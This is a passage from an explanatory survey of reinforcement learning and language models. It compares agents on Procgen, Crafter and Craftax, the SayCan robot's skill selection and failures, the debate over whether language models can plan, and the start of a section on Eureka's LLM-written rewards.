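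*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find the useful levels automatically. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin is out of place in 1% of training levels. Ignoring the coin lowers the agent's average return by at most 0.01, so training may never correct the habit. Training can instead use levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin then keeps getting levels with the coin out of place.

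A policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum provably does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods produced goal misgeneralisation less often than ordinary random sampling of levels, but did not eliminate it. The approach also needs a generator that can produce levels that expose a wrongly learned goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

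### Practice on billions of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) took variety much further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world whose tasks differ in layout, goals and rules. For example, a rule may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

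AdA gets up to six tries at each training task and remembers the earlier ones, so it practices trying something else after a failure, which the guessing agent never learned to do. The match with the epistemic POMDP isn't exact. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains that an agent like AdA faces a real range of tasks chosen in advance, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one true environment that the agent is unsure about.

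AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's normal speed. Software picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks with its weights fixed, and it improved with more tries on over 80% of them. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially when the network was large.

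This is strong evidence that RL alone can produce agents that adapt quickly. But the new tasks still came from XLand, and AdA failed some that people could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such broad practice also helps an agent learn a particular hard task. Its program generates two-dimensional machines out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones. The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on tens of millions of these tasks, favouring those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time.

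The agents then faced 74 levels designed by hand. They solved most of the small levels without further practice, but fewer of the medium ones, and they improved slowly on the large ones. On one level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. PPO trained from scratch never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent reached it about 5% of the time before any training on that level, and a little extra training made it reliable.

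As with the combination lock, RL needs an occasional success to learn from, and the earlier practice supplied it. Practice made such a dramatic difference on only 2 of the 74 levels, though training the general agent further usually beat starting from scratch. An agent trained purely by RL can therefore bring useful knowledge to a new task from practice on other tasks, without any text, but this practice is feasible only where simulation takes little compute.

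Training on varied simulations can also carry over to real machines. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that one policy trained on many generated racetracks flew real drones on new tracks without further training. Researchers have begun training language models with RL on some games and testing them on others, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026).

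### Pretrained models on the same games

A model pretrained on text and images might need much less practice, since it already has information about coins and monsters. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models on all 16 Procgen games without training them further. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general models, and the other three are robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. The researchers gave the models screens from recordings of expert RL agents and checked whether they chose the expert's action.

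The models did badly at matching the expert's recorded actions. The robot model OpenVLA had the highest match rate, about 27% on CoinRun, while GPT-4o matched only 1% of actions in the shooting game StarPilot. OpenVLA's score may overstate its ability, because the method of converting its outputs into button presses favours "do nothing", and the recordings used that label as a default for some of the expert's actions.

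This is weak evidence about how well pretrained models can play. None of the five models played a game, and an action that differs from the expert's can be just as good. Keshari found that Procgen's 15 actions have only 4 to 11 distinct effects, depending on the game. GPT-4o and one of the robot models also often gave answers in an invalid format, more than 80% of the time in some games. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about newer ones from their scores. The pattern of errors is more informative. GPT-4o did worst in games that require firing at the right moment, which depends more on timing than on knowing what the objects are.

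## Crafter and Craftax: a language model's hints against billions of steps of practice

Crafter is a survival game that both kinds of agent have played, so it allows a more direct comparison than Procgen does. It resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft seen from above. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. A program generates a new world for each episode.

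Crafter has 22 achievements, which form a tree of prerequisites. The player uses wood to make a crafting table, then stands near the table to make a pickaxe from more wood. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone, a stone pickaxe extracts iron, and only an iron pickaxe extracts diamonds. An agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks an achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered.

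*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced two faster versions of Crafter. Craftax-Classic reproduces the original almost exactly but runs about 250 times faster, because the game and the learning algorithm share one graphics processor. The full Craftax adds eight floors below the surface, armour, spells and a final boss, for a total of 67 achievements. Potion effects change at random in every episode, so an agent has to discover them again each time. Even one of the designers needed about five hours of play to unlock everything in a single game.

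### How the games are scored

Crafter has two measures. One is the reward, which can reach about 22. The other, called the score, combines the success rates on all the achievements:

S = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. This measure favours breadth. An agent that always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the others scores √101 − 1, or about 9%. An agent that unlocks each of the 22 in half its episodes scores 50%, although both average 11 achievements per episode.

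Papers usually report Craftax results as a percentage of the maximum reward, which is 226. Each achievement is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on its difficulty. Matthews and colleagues added these weights because agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out. All 22 achievements from Crafter are worth 1 point each, so an agent that mastered Crafter and learned nothing else would score just under 10% on Craftax.

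The amount of practice matters even more. Crafter's original rules allow 1 million steps, about 56 hours of play at five actions per second. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO earned a reward of only 4.2 within this limit. When Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory for 1 billion steps on Craftax-Classic, which took 51 minutes, it averaged 90% of the maximum reward. That agent also received the map as symbols, which are easier to learn from than pixels, but a thousand times as much practice must account for much of the difference. Results at 1 million steps mostly measure sample efficiency, whereas results at 1 billion are closer to measuring what a method can eventually learn.

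### Goals suggested by a language model

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to choose what an agent practises. Their method, ELLM, repeats these steps:

1. A program describes the agent's surroundings and condition in words.
2. The language model Codex receives the description, the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" It replies with goals, such as chopping down a tree.
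3. The program removes any goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and the program describes what happened.
5. A smaller language model converts this description and each goal into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the meanings are similar. If the best match passes a threshold, the agent earns a reward equal to the similarity.

In symbols, the reward is the largest value of cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if that exceeds a threshold T, and zero otherwise, where c describes what happened, the gᵢ are the goals, and E converts text into a vector. Because the formula compares meanings, a goal can count even if Codex words it differently from the program. The agent learns from these rewards by deep Q-learning and doesn't receive the game's own points during this phase.

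ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents that sought novelty in various ways unlocked fewer than 3, and one that earned rewards for a hand-made list of sensible goals unlocked 9. The most useful comparison is with an agent that got a reward for every new combination of verb and object it carried out, sensible or not. Like ELLM's agents, it had a program to recognise what it had done, so the main difference was that it had no judgement about which goals were worth pursuing.

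However, Du and colleagues had changed the game, which made this judgement more valuable. Crafter's single "do" command eats, attacks or collects, depending on what the player is facing. They replaced it with a separate command for each combination of verb and object, including useless ones like "eat zombie". This is a fair test, because a robot has no all-purpose command either, but it also gives a language model many nonsensical commands to filter out. They also weakened the enemies and reduced the materials needed for the crafting table, so the 6 achievements are not comparable with results from ordinary Crafter.

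Only 65% of Codex's suggestions were both sensible and possible. About 5% were impossible under the game's rules and never produced a reward, because the agent could not carry them out. Another 14% did not fit the situation and produced only 1% of the rewards. The remaining 16% defied common sense but produced 32% of the rewards, so the agent spent a good part of its practice on useless behaviour.

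Missing suggestions can do more damage. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and all ten achievements involving stone, coal, iron or diamonds require one. As with the combination lock, a prior that leaves out one necessary step can block everything after it. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus, which would sometimes reward the agent for steps missing from the language model's suggestions.

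They also tested ELLM in a simulated house, where the agent had to put misplaced objects where they belonged. The language model recognised 86 to 88% of the correct places in two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. ELLM's agents had much higher success rates in the first two rooms, as one would expect if the quality of the advice matters.

### Reading the paper instead of practising

Wu and colleagues built an agent, SPRING, that played without any practice. It started with the source text of the paper that introduced Crafter. GPT-4 picked out the paragraphs relevant to playing and summarised the objects, goals, actions and requirements. Every later prompt included this summary.

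During play, a program matched the screen against pictures of the game's objects and described the scene in text, including details such as how many steps away the nearest tree was. GPT-4 then answered nine fixed questions at every step. For example, it had to list the three most important tasks and check whether each possible action's requirements were met. Its earlier answers went into the prompts for later questions, and its last answer named the action to take.

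| Agent | Score | Reward | Training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not applicable |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 | 1 million |
| Random play | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

SPRING's score was nearly double DreamerV3's, but its reward was only 5% higher, well within the variation between runs. SPRING did especially well on difficult achievements such as collecting iron, which RL agents rarely unlocked, and these count heavily toward the score.

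RL agents have since earned more reward than SPRING. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, trained an agent with a world model and no language model on Craftax-Classic, which differs slightly from Crafter. After 1 million steps, the agent earned 69.7% of the maximum reward, or about 15.3 points, more than SPRING or the human experts had earned in Crafter. The result suggests that much of the weakness of RL agents in 2023 came from their algorithms, since a better algorithm overcame it without any text.

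SPRING depended heavily on the text it was given. Without the summary of the paper, its reward fell from 12.3 to 0.5, which is worse than random play. With only a description of the actions, it reached 8.2, so most of the benefit came from knowing the available actions and their requirements.

GPT-4 could answer most questions about the rules without the paper, though. It got 81% right on a quiz of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter from Tang and colleagues. The agent without the summary probably failed because it was prompted to choose from an action list it no longer had.

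The software and the choice of model mattered about as much as the text. The reward was 2.4 with one question per step instead of nine, and 3.3 with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING performed worse with the newer GPT-4-turbo, possibly because more consistent answers made it more likely to get stuck.

The paper was also an incomplete guide. It did not present placing a stone on the ground as useful, so SPRING never did it, although it is an easy achievement for an agent exploring at random. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reuses SPRING's summary as a manual, notes that this manual omits how many stones a furnace takes.

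### Hints that the learner can ignore

ELLM builds the language model's advice into the reward, and SPRING follows it at every step. Another method shows the advice to an RL agent and lets it learn when the advice is useful. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, did this with PPO in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. Every few steps, a language model received a text map and recommended an action. The recommendation was added to the agent's observation, along with a marker showing whether there was one. The reward stayed the same, so the agent earned nothing for following a hint unless the hint helped with the task.

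The table gives success rates after training, with hints every five steps.

| Task | No hints | Language model's hints | Perfect hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object in a described place | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The hints did not change the final result on the easiest task, but they helped the agent reach a 50% success rate nine times sooner. On the hardest task, they raised the success rate by 71% in relative terms. This gain was fragile, since the success rate was only 18.9% when the agent received hints every ten steps.

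The comparison also favoured the hints, because the language model saw the written instruction and the agent without hints did not. When the RL agents could also read the instruction, they succeeded on the hardest task 15.9% of the time without hints and 20.4% with them. Some of the original benefit may therefore have come from the hints passing on the instruction. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand and found that 73% recommended the best action, so the agent could benefit from ignoring some of them.

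Other methods query the language model less often. In *LLM-Explorer* (2025), one language model reviews the agent's learning progress, and a second then sets the probabilities with which the agent explores each action over the next several episodes. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose goals for an RL agent on Craftax-Classic. After 5 million steps, PPO alone scored lower than every guided agent. But PPO is still far from its final score at that point, and another 995 million steps take less than an hour. The experiment is good evidence that guidance speeds up early learning, but it doesn't show much about the scores the agents would eventually reach.

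### Twenty billion steps from scratch

Craftax looked too hard for RL in 2024. Matthews and colleagues trained several agents for 1 billion steps each. PPO learned most of the basic achievements, and PPO with memory made some progress on the intermediate ones, but the agents almost never got beyond the first dungeon floor. Novelty bonuses did not help, and one significantly reduced the reward. Training PPO with memory for 10 billion steps barely improved its performance.

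Two years later, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) described an agent that gets much further. Cornelisse used PPO to train a 14-million-parameter network with memory from scratch for 20 billion steps. The agent makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth dungeon level, two above the final boss. Its return is 162, or 71% of the maximum. She reports this as the return of an episode, so it may come from one particular game rather than being the agent's average.

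To see how hard it is to get started, Cornelisse ran an untrained network, which acts almost at random, for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It entered the dungeon in about 4 episodes and placed a stone in about 10, but never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. Luck alone won't unlock some of those 53, such as defeating a fire elemental. It could unlock others, because zero successes in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.3% per episode, and an agent gets far more than 1,000 episodes in 20 billion steps.

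Each achievement the agent learns brings others within reach, so it doesn't have to get to the late ones from a random start. Once it reliably makes a wooden pickaxe, random variations in its behaviour will sometimes break a stone, and then once it reliably gathers stone, they will sometimes produce a stone pickaxe. Cornelisse calls this reachability, a term from earlier research.

The reward for each achievement works like a click after each correct action on the combination lock, so the agent has to stumble on only one new step at a time. The agent learned from scratch, but the designers of Craftax had already divided the game into 67 steps and set larger rewards for the dungeons. Cornelisse's result shows that an agent can make a lot of progress without a language model when somebody has written down good intermediate goals. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the only reward comes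 at the end.

Reachable rewards make progress possible, but the agents of 2024 had the same rewards and still got stuck. Doubling the 10 billion steps is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the first 10 billion achieved so little. One plausible cause of the earlier failure is that PPO was changing its policy too much after each batch of play. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can stop an agent from improving. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of which actions help. If the policy changes a lot in response to each estimate, it keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

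They tested this by limiting how far each update could move agents that had stopped improving. The agents immediately started improving again, and loosening the limit lowered their performance. Collecting more data before each update also helps. On Kinetix, the generated physics puzzles, agents trained with standard settings stopped improving before 10 billion steps, while PPO with over a million parallel copies of the game kept improving up to a trillion steps.

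The Craftax runs of 2024 show a similar pattern. In both the 1-billion-step and 10-billion-step runs, the reward rose faster near the end, when the algorithm was making its smallest adjustments. This pattern fits the explanation only loosely, because Beukman and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate could not make up for overly large policy changes. They also did not run their experiments on Craftax, so their results support this explanation of Cornelisse's success only indirectly.

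### What each approach costs

| Agent and game | Steps of practice | Language-model calls | What people supplied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELLM, modified Crafter | 5 million | One request for goals per step | Descriptions of states and events, example prompts | About 6 achievements per episode |
| SPRING, Crafter | 0 | Nine per step of play | The game's paper, a screen describer, nine questions | Reward of 12.3 out of 22 |
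| Dedieu and colleagues' agent, Craftax-Classic | 1 million | 0 | A reward for each achievement | 69.7% of maximum reward |
| PPO with memory, Craftax-Classic | 1 billion | 0 | A reward for each achievement | 90% of maximum reward |
| Cornelisse's agent, Craftax | 20 billion | 0 | Weighted rewards for 67 achievements | 71% of maximum reward |

Twenty billion steps would take a person about 127 years at five actions per second. Matthews and colleagues measured up to 267,000 steps per second on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, the same practice takes about 21 hours, though Cornelisse's network may well run slower. MineRL, an RL version of Minecraft, ran at only 133 steps per second on the same machine, so the same practice would take nearly five years.

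Frequent advice from a language model is hard to combine with such fast practice. At Craftax's top speed, one hint every five steps would require about 53,000 answers per second. Jain and Grossmann consider the cost of these calls the main limitation of their method. SPRING avoids training, but it needs 4,500 answers for every 500-step game, no matter how many games it has already played. An RL policy takes a lot of computation to train but very little to run.

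The language model also needs the game described in words. Du and colleagues showed that a network can learn to write these descriptions from about 850 human examples and 900 artificial ones. ELLM still worked fairly well with the network's descriptions, although they sometimes included things the agent had not done. Language-model agents in *Learning When to Plan* (2025) also play Crafter from written descriptions, which the BALROG benchmark supplies.

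Having the language model write code in advance avoids most of these calls. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a language model invents skills and writes programs that reward an RL agent for learning them. *SCALAR* (2026) divides the work similarly. On Craftax-Classic, CODE-SHARP's agents learned to make iron tools in more than 94% of attempts and mined diamonds in 16%. The language model could read the game's source code, but the researchers had removed all references to the achievements. PPO also learned to make iron tools reliably in a billion steps, but it relied on rewards that Craftax's designers had written for each achievement along the way, whereas CODE-SHARP's language model wrote the rewards itself.

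There is much less evidence about language models that play the full Craftax themselves. Wizwand's *Dungeon on Craftax*, an online results table from February 2026, lists a score of 10.59 for an agent in which a language model reasons before choosing each action. It lists 38.19 for PPO agents trained for particular tasks and 87.4 for CODE-SHARP. The table omits the unit and the language model's name, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the low score is a poor guide to what current models could do.

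## SayCan: a robot that lets a language model choose its next skill

A physical robot can't practise for 20 billion steps, as the best Craftax agent did, so knowledge from text could help it even more. SayCan (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*) was an influential early attempt to use that knowledge. It gave a one-armed kitchen robot on wheels a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and used a language model to help choose among them.

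### How the robot chooses

The software computes two numbers for each skill on the list. Google's language model PaLM supplies the probability that the skill's description would come next in a written plan for carrying out the instruction. A value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at the skill from its current situation. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

next skill = argmax over π of p(ℓ_π | i, h) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

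Here i is the instruction, h is the list of steps so far, s is the current state, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying the two numbers makes sense if a failed skill makes no progress and a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gives.

A value function predicts expected return. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, the expected return equals the probability of success, so a skill that works seven times out of ten has an expected return of 0.7.

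The actual system scored different kinds of skill in different ways. The learned value function for picking things up ranged from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled it to between 0 and 1. For moving around, they used the distance to the target instead of a learned estimate. They gave "done", which ends the plan, a fixed value of 0.1.

Suppose someone spills a drink and asks for help. A language model on its own may suggest vacuuming it up, which doesn't help if there is no vacuum cleaner. The numbers below are invented, and so is the vacuum skill, which the real robot did not have.

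| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the vacuum cleaner | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Find a sponge | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores the vacuum cleaner highest, but the value function scores it near zero because the robot can't see one. The robot can't see a sponge yet either, so it goes to find one. The software then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up might score 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The software repeats this until "done" has the highest score.

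The real robot had no skill for wiping, so it responded to a spill by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person. The *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* website shows a real case like the second row of the table. The language model scored picking up the sponge higher than finding it, but the value function led the robot to find it first.

SayCan used RL to learn its value functions, but its arm movements for picking things up came from imitation. People operated ten robots remotely over 11 months and recorded 68,000 demonstrations, and the researchers added 12,000 successful attempts by the robots. The RL training took place in a simulator and also used demonstrations. Ahn and colleagues had trained policies with RL too, but the imitation policies succeeded more often at that stage.

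### What went wrong in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, in a mock kitchen where it had trained and in a real office kitchen. The instructions required anywhere from one skill to ten or more. The researchers had proposed 551 skills but used only those that worked well enough and were useful in longer tasks. Three people judged each plan and each attempt, and two had to agree that it was a success.

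The robot chose a correct plan for 84% of instructions in the mock kitchen and completed 74% of them. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%. If a wrong plan never completes the task, the failures divide as follows:

| Kitchen | Completed | Wrong plan | Right plan, failed movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mock | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Real | 60% | 19% | 21% |

Moving to the real kitchen barely affected the robot's planning but doubled its movement failures. Even with perfect plans, it would have failed roughly a fifth of the tasks there, and probably more, because it would also have fumbled some of the tasks it originally planned wrongly. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the robot planned all 21 test runs correctly but completed only a third of them, often because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

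Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and the other 35% to the value functions. On long tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two requested objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having it write a short explanation before choosing a skill helped with such requests.

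Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The value functions helped most on the 11 instructions that tested the same request at different stages of a task, such as when the robot was already holding the can it had to move. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with value functions and 18% without them. On many of the other instructions, the language model did nearly as well alone because the usual order of steps suited the situation.

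A better language model also helped. Replacing PaLM with an older model, FLAN, lowered the completion rate in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%. But PaLM needed examples of how to write a plan. In a text-only simulation, it produced complete plans for 10% of instructions with no examples, 64% with one and 88% with seventeen. In nearly half of the failures without examples, PaLM's only mistake was not ending the plan. Without counting that mistake, the score with no examples was about 50%, so PaLM could already work out the steps for many of the tasks.

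### Noticing a failed step

SayCan can combine skills in new ways, but only skills already on its list. If a task requires wiping and the list has no wiping skill, the robot can't complete the task, whatever the language model outputs. Adding a skill requires a policy, a way to estimate the policy's chance of success, and an example for the prompt.

The software also records each chosen skill as done, whether or not it worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the record still lists "pick up the sponge", so the language model will probably favour carrying the sponge to the person next. The value function might prevent this, but Ahn and colleagues set the chance of success for putting an object down to 1, assuming that the language model would suggest it only after a pick-up. The robot could therefore finish its plan with an empty gripper.

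Long tasks make this worse because the probabilities multiply, as in the combination lock. If each skill works 95% of the time, a sequence of ten succeeds only about 60% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Inner Monologue* (2022), some of the same researchers added feedback to the prompt. After each skill, a detector outputs text indicating whether the skill succeeded. The prompt can also list the objects in view, and the language model can generate a question about the scene. The model uses all this to choose the next skill, so it can repeat a failed step or change the plan.

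The team compared the systems in 120 runs in a kitchen. SayCan completed 30.8% of its tasks. Adding reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding descriptions of the objects raised it to 60.4%. SayCan scored lower than in its own test partly because people deliberately made skills fail in some runs. The 60.4% somewhat overstates what the system could do on its own, because a person supplied the object descriptions. Feedback has limited value when the robot's motor skills are poor, since a robot that can't open a drawer will fail on the second attempt too.

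### Can a language model plan at all?

SayCan never checks that a whole sequence of steps will work. In a kitchen this often does little harm, since fetching a sponge doesn't make it harder to fetch an apple. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that tasks like these, whose steps rarely interfere with each other, have made language models look like better planners than they are. They think language models know a lot about what actions do and the order in which people usually do things, but can't reliably use this knowledge to build a sequence in which no step blocks a later one.

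Blocksworld, an old puzzle from AI research, tests this. One hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The hand has to move the yellow block to the table and then stack the orange block on the red one. The rules also allow putting the yellow block on the red one, but there it would block the orange one.

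*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes 600 Blocksworld problems and uses a program to check the answers. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%. Other versions of the problems keep the same rules but rename the objects and actions with either misleading words or random strings. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words. An ordinary planning program does equally well with or without the renaming because it doesn't use the names' meanings.

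Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that language models mostly retrieve plans resembling ones in their training data. Strange names may also be harder to keep track of, as the disguised games earlier suggest, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the old ones. If the names were the only obstacle, the translation should have helped much more.

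Kambhampati and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that a language model can't search for longer when a problem needs it, because it uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. This is a good argument about models that answer immediately, but it is much weaker for models that write out their reasoning first, because those can use more tokens on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues had tried prompting for step-by-step reasoning and found that it helped little, but their models hadn't had much training in that kind of reasoning.

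They propose having the language model suggest plans and an external checker test them against the rules. The software sends any errors back to the model for another try. The checker can reject every bad plan, but it can't make the model produce a good one. With up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82% on ordinary Blocksworld but reached only about 10% on the renamed version.

GPT-4 was asked to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It did worse when it checked its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct one.

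SayCan's value function is a partial checker of this kind. It evaluates only the next step, and because it is learned, it can be wrong.

### Reasoning models change the scores

The objection was strongest against models from before late 2024. OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, writes out long private reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested a preview version in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names, on which no earlier model they tested had scored above 5%.

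It still solved only 37.3% of problems when the names were random strings, and only 23.6% of ordinary problems that need at least 20 steps. Given problems with no solution, it recognised only 27% of them as unsolvable and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54%. It took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem, while the planning program Fast Downward solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

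Newer models do well on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. They later updated the paper with 2026 models. The disguised versions of the tasks replaced names with random strings, and a program checked every plan.

| Planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
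| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planning program | 234 | 234 |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical program on tasks with ordinary names and nearly matched it on tasks with disguised ones. In Blocksworld, it solved 34 of 45 tasks with ordinary names and 31 with disguised ones, while the classical program solved 29. It did much worse than that program in some other areas, such as planning routes for planetary rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and the program solved 31.

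Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other familiar kinds of task despite the disguise. It never recognised the other four kinds, yet disguising them only reduced the number it solved from 141 to 134. Recalling familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

Results still depend heavily on the model and how researchers run it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models, including some from 2026, on a version of PlanBench's Blocksworld with misleading names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. The GPT-5.4 result is suspicious because, across four PlanBench tasks, it averaged about 28% while the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning. The scores are also less reliable because another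 language model graded the answers, rather than a checking program.

La Malfa and colleagues then had the models translate each problem into a formal planning language and passed the translation to a classical planner. GPT-5.4's score rose from 33% to 100%, while the score of Gemini, which already planned well, hardly changed. Outside help matters much more for models that plan badly on their own.

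The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but there is still good reason to check their plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, already took roughly this position. It describes reasoning models as better but still fallible planners whose plans a checker should test. Checking is easy wherever somebody has written down the exact rules. Classical planners also need far less computing power than language models, and often solve a task within seconds on one processor. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a kitchen that covers spilled drinks and slippery sponges, so a robot there has to rely more on feedback.

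### Robots without a list of skills

Better planning would have prevented at most about half of SayCan's failures in the real kitchen. The rest were failures of movement. The robot could also attempt only tasks that its list of skills covered. Robotics researchers have since turned to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements directly.

In 2022, Ahn and colleagues fed each full instruction straight into the network that moved the robot's arm, and it completed none of the 101 tasks. The network had learned short commands such as "pick up the apple", so it had no practice at breaking a request into steps. A vision-language-action model also takes the instruction directly, but it typically starts from a network pretrained on images and text, then trains on recordings of robots at work. The network that controls the movements therefore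 contains some of the knowledge that SayCan kept in a separate language model.

This removes the fixed list, but it also removes SayCan's two scores for each skill, which were useful because they let people see why the robot chose it. Some newer systems divide the work in a similar way to SayCan. A reasoning model chooses the next step and describes it in words, and a separate vision-language-action model carries it out. The second model can attempt any step that words can describe, though it may fail.

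Physical Intelligence designed its π0.5 model, released in April 2025, for what it calls open-world generalisation, meaning useful behaviour in places that were not part of the model's training. This is the same problem as the generalisation gap in CoinRun, but harder, because nobody can generate thousands of new homes from a seed number as CoinRun does with its levels. SayCan's real kitchen was a milder test, since the mock kitchen copied its layout.

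These systems have brought RL back to improve policies that already work to some extent. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π*0.6, which learns from its own experience as well as from demonstrations. *Z-1* (2026) aims to make RL training of such models more efficient. *VLRLA* (2026) applies in-context RL, in which a robot adapts during use using a record of its recent attempts, much as AdA did in simulation.

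As in Kinetix, the earlier training produces the occasional successes that RL learns from. But RL still needs a reward for each task. In SayCan, people watched videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded, which is slow. A language model can instead write the reward as code, as in Eureka.

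## Eureka: a language model that writes the reward function

For a simulated robot, a reward function is a short program that turns the state of the simulation into a number. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write these programs. People usually write them by hand, with a lot of trial and error. In a survey the paper cites, 92% of RL researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% said their final rewards were not the best possible.

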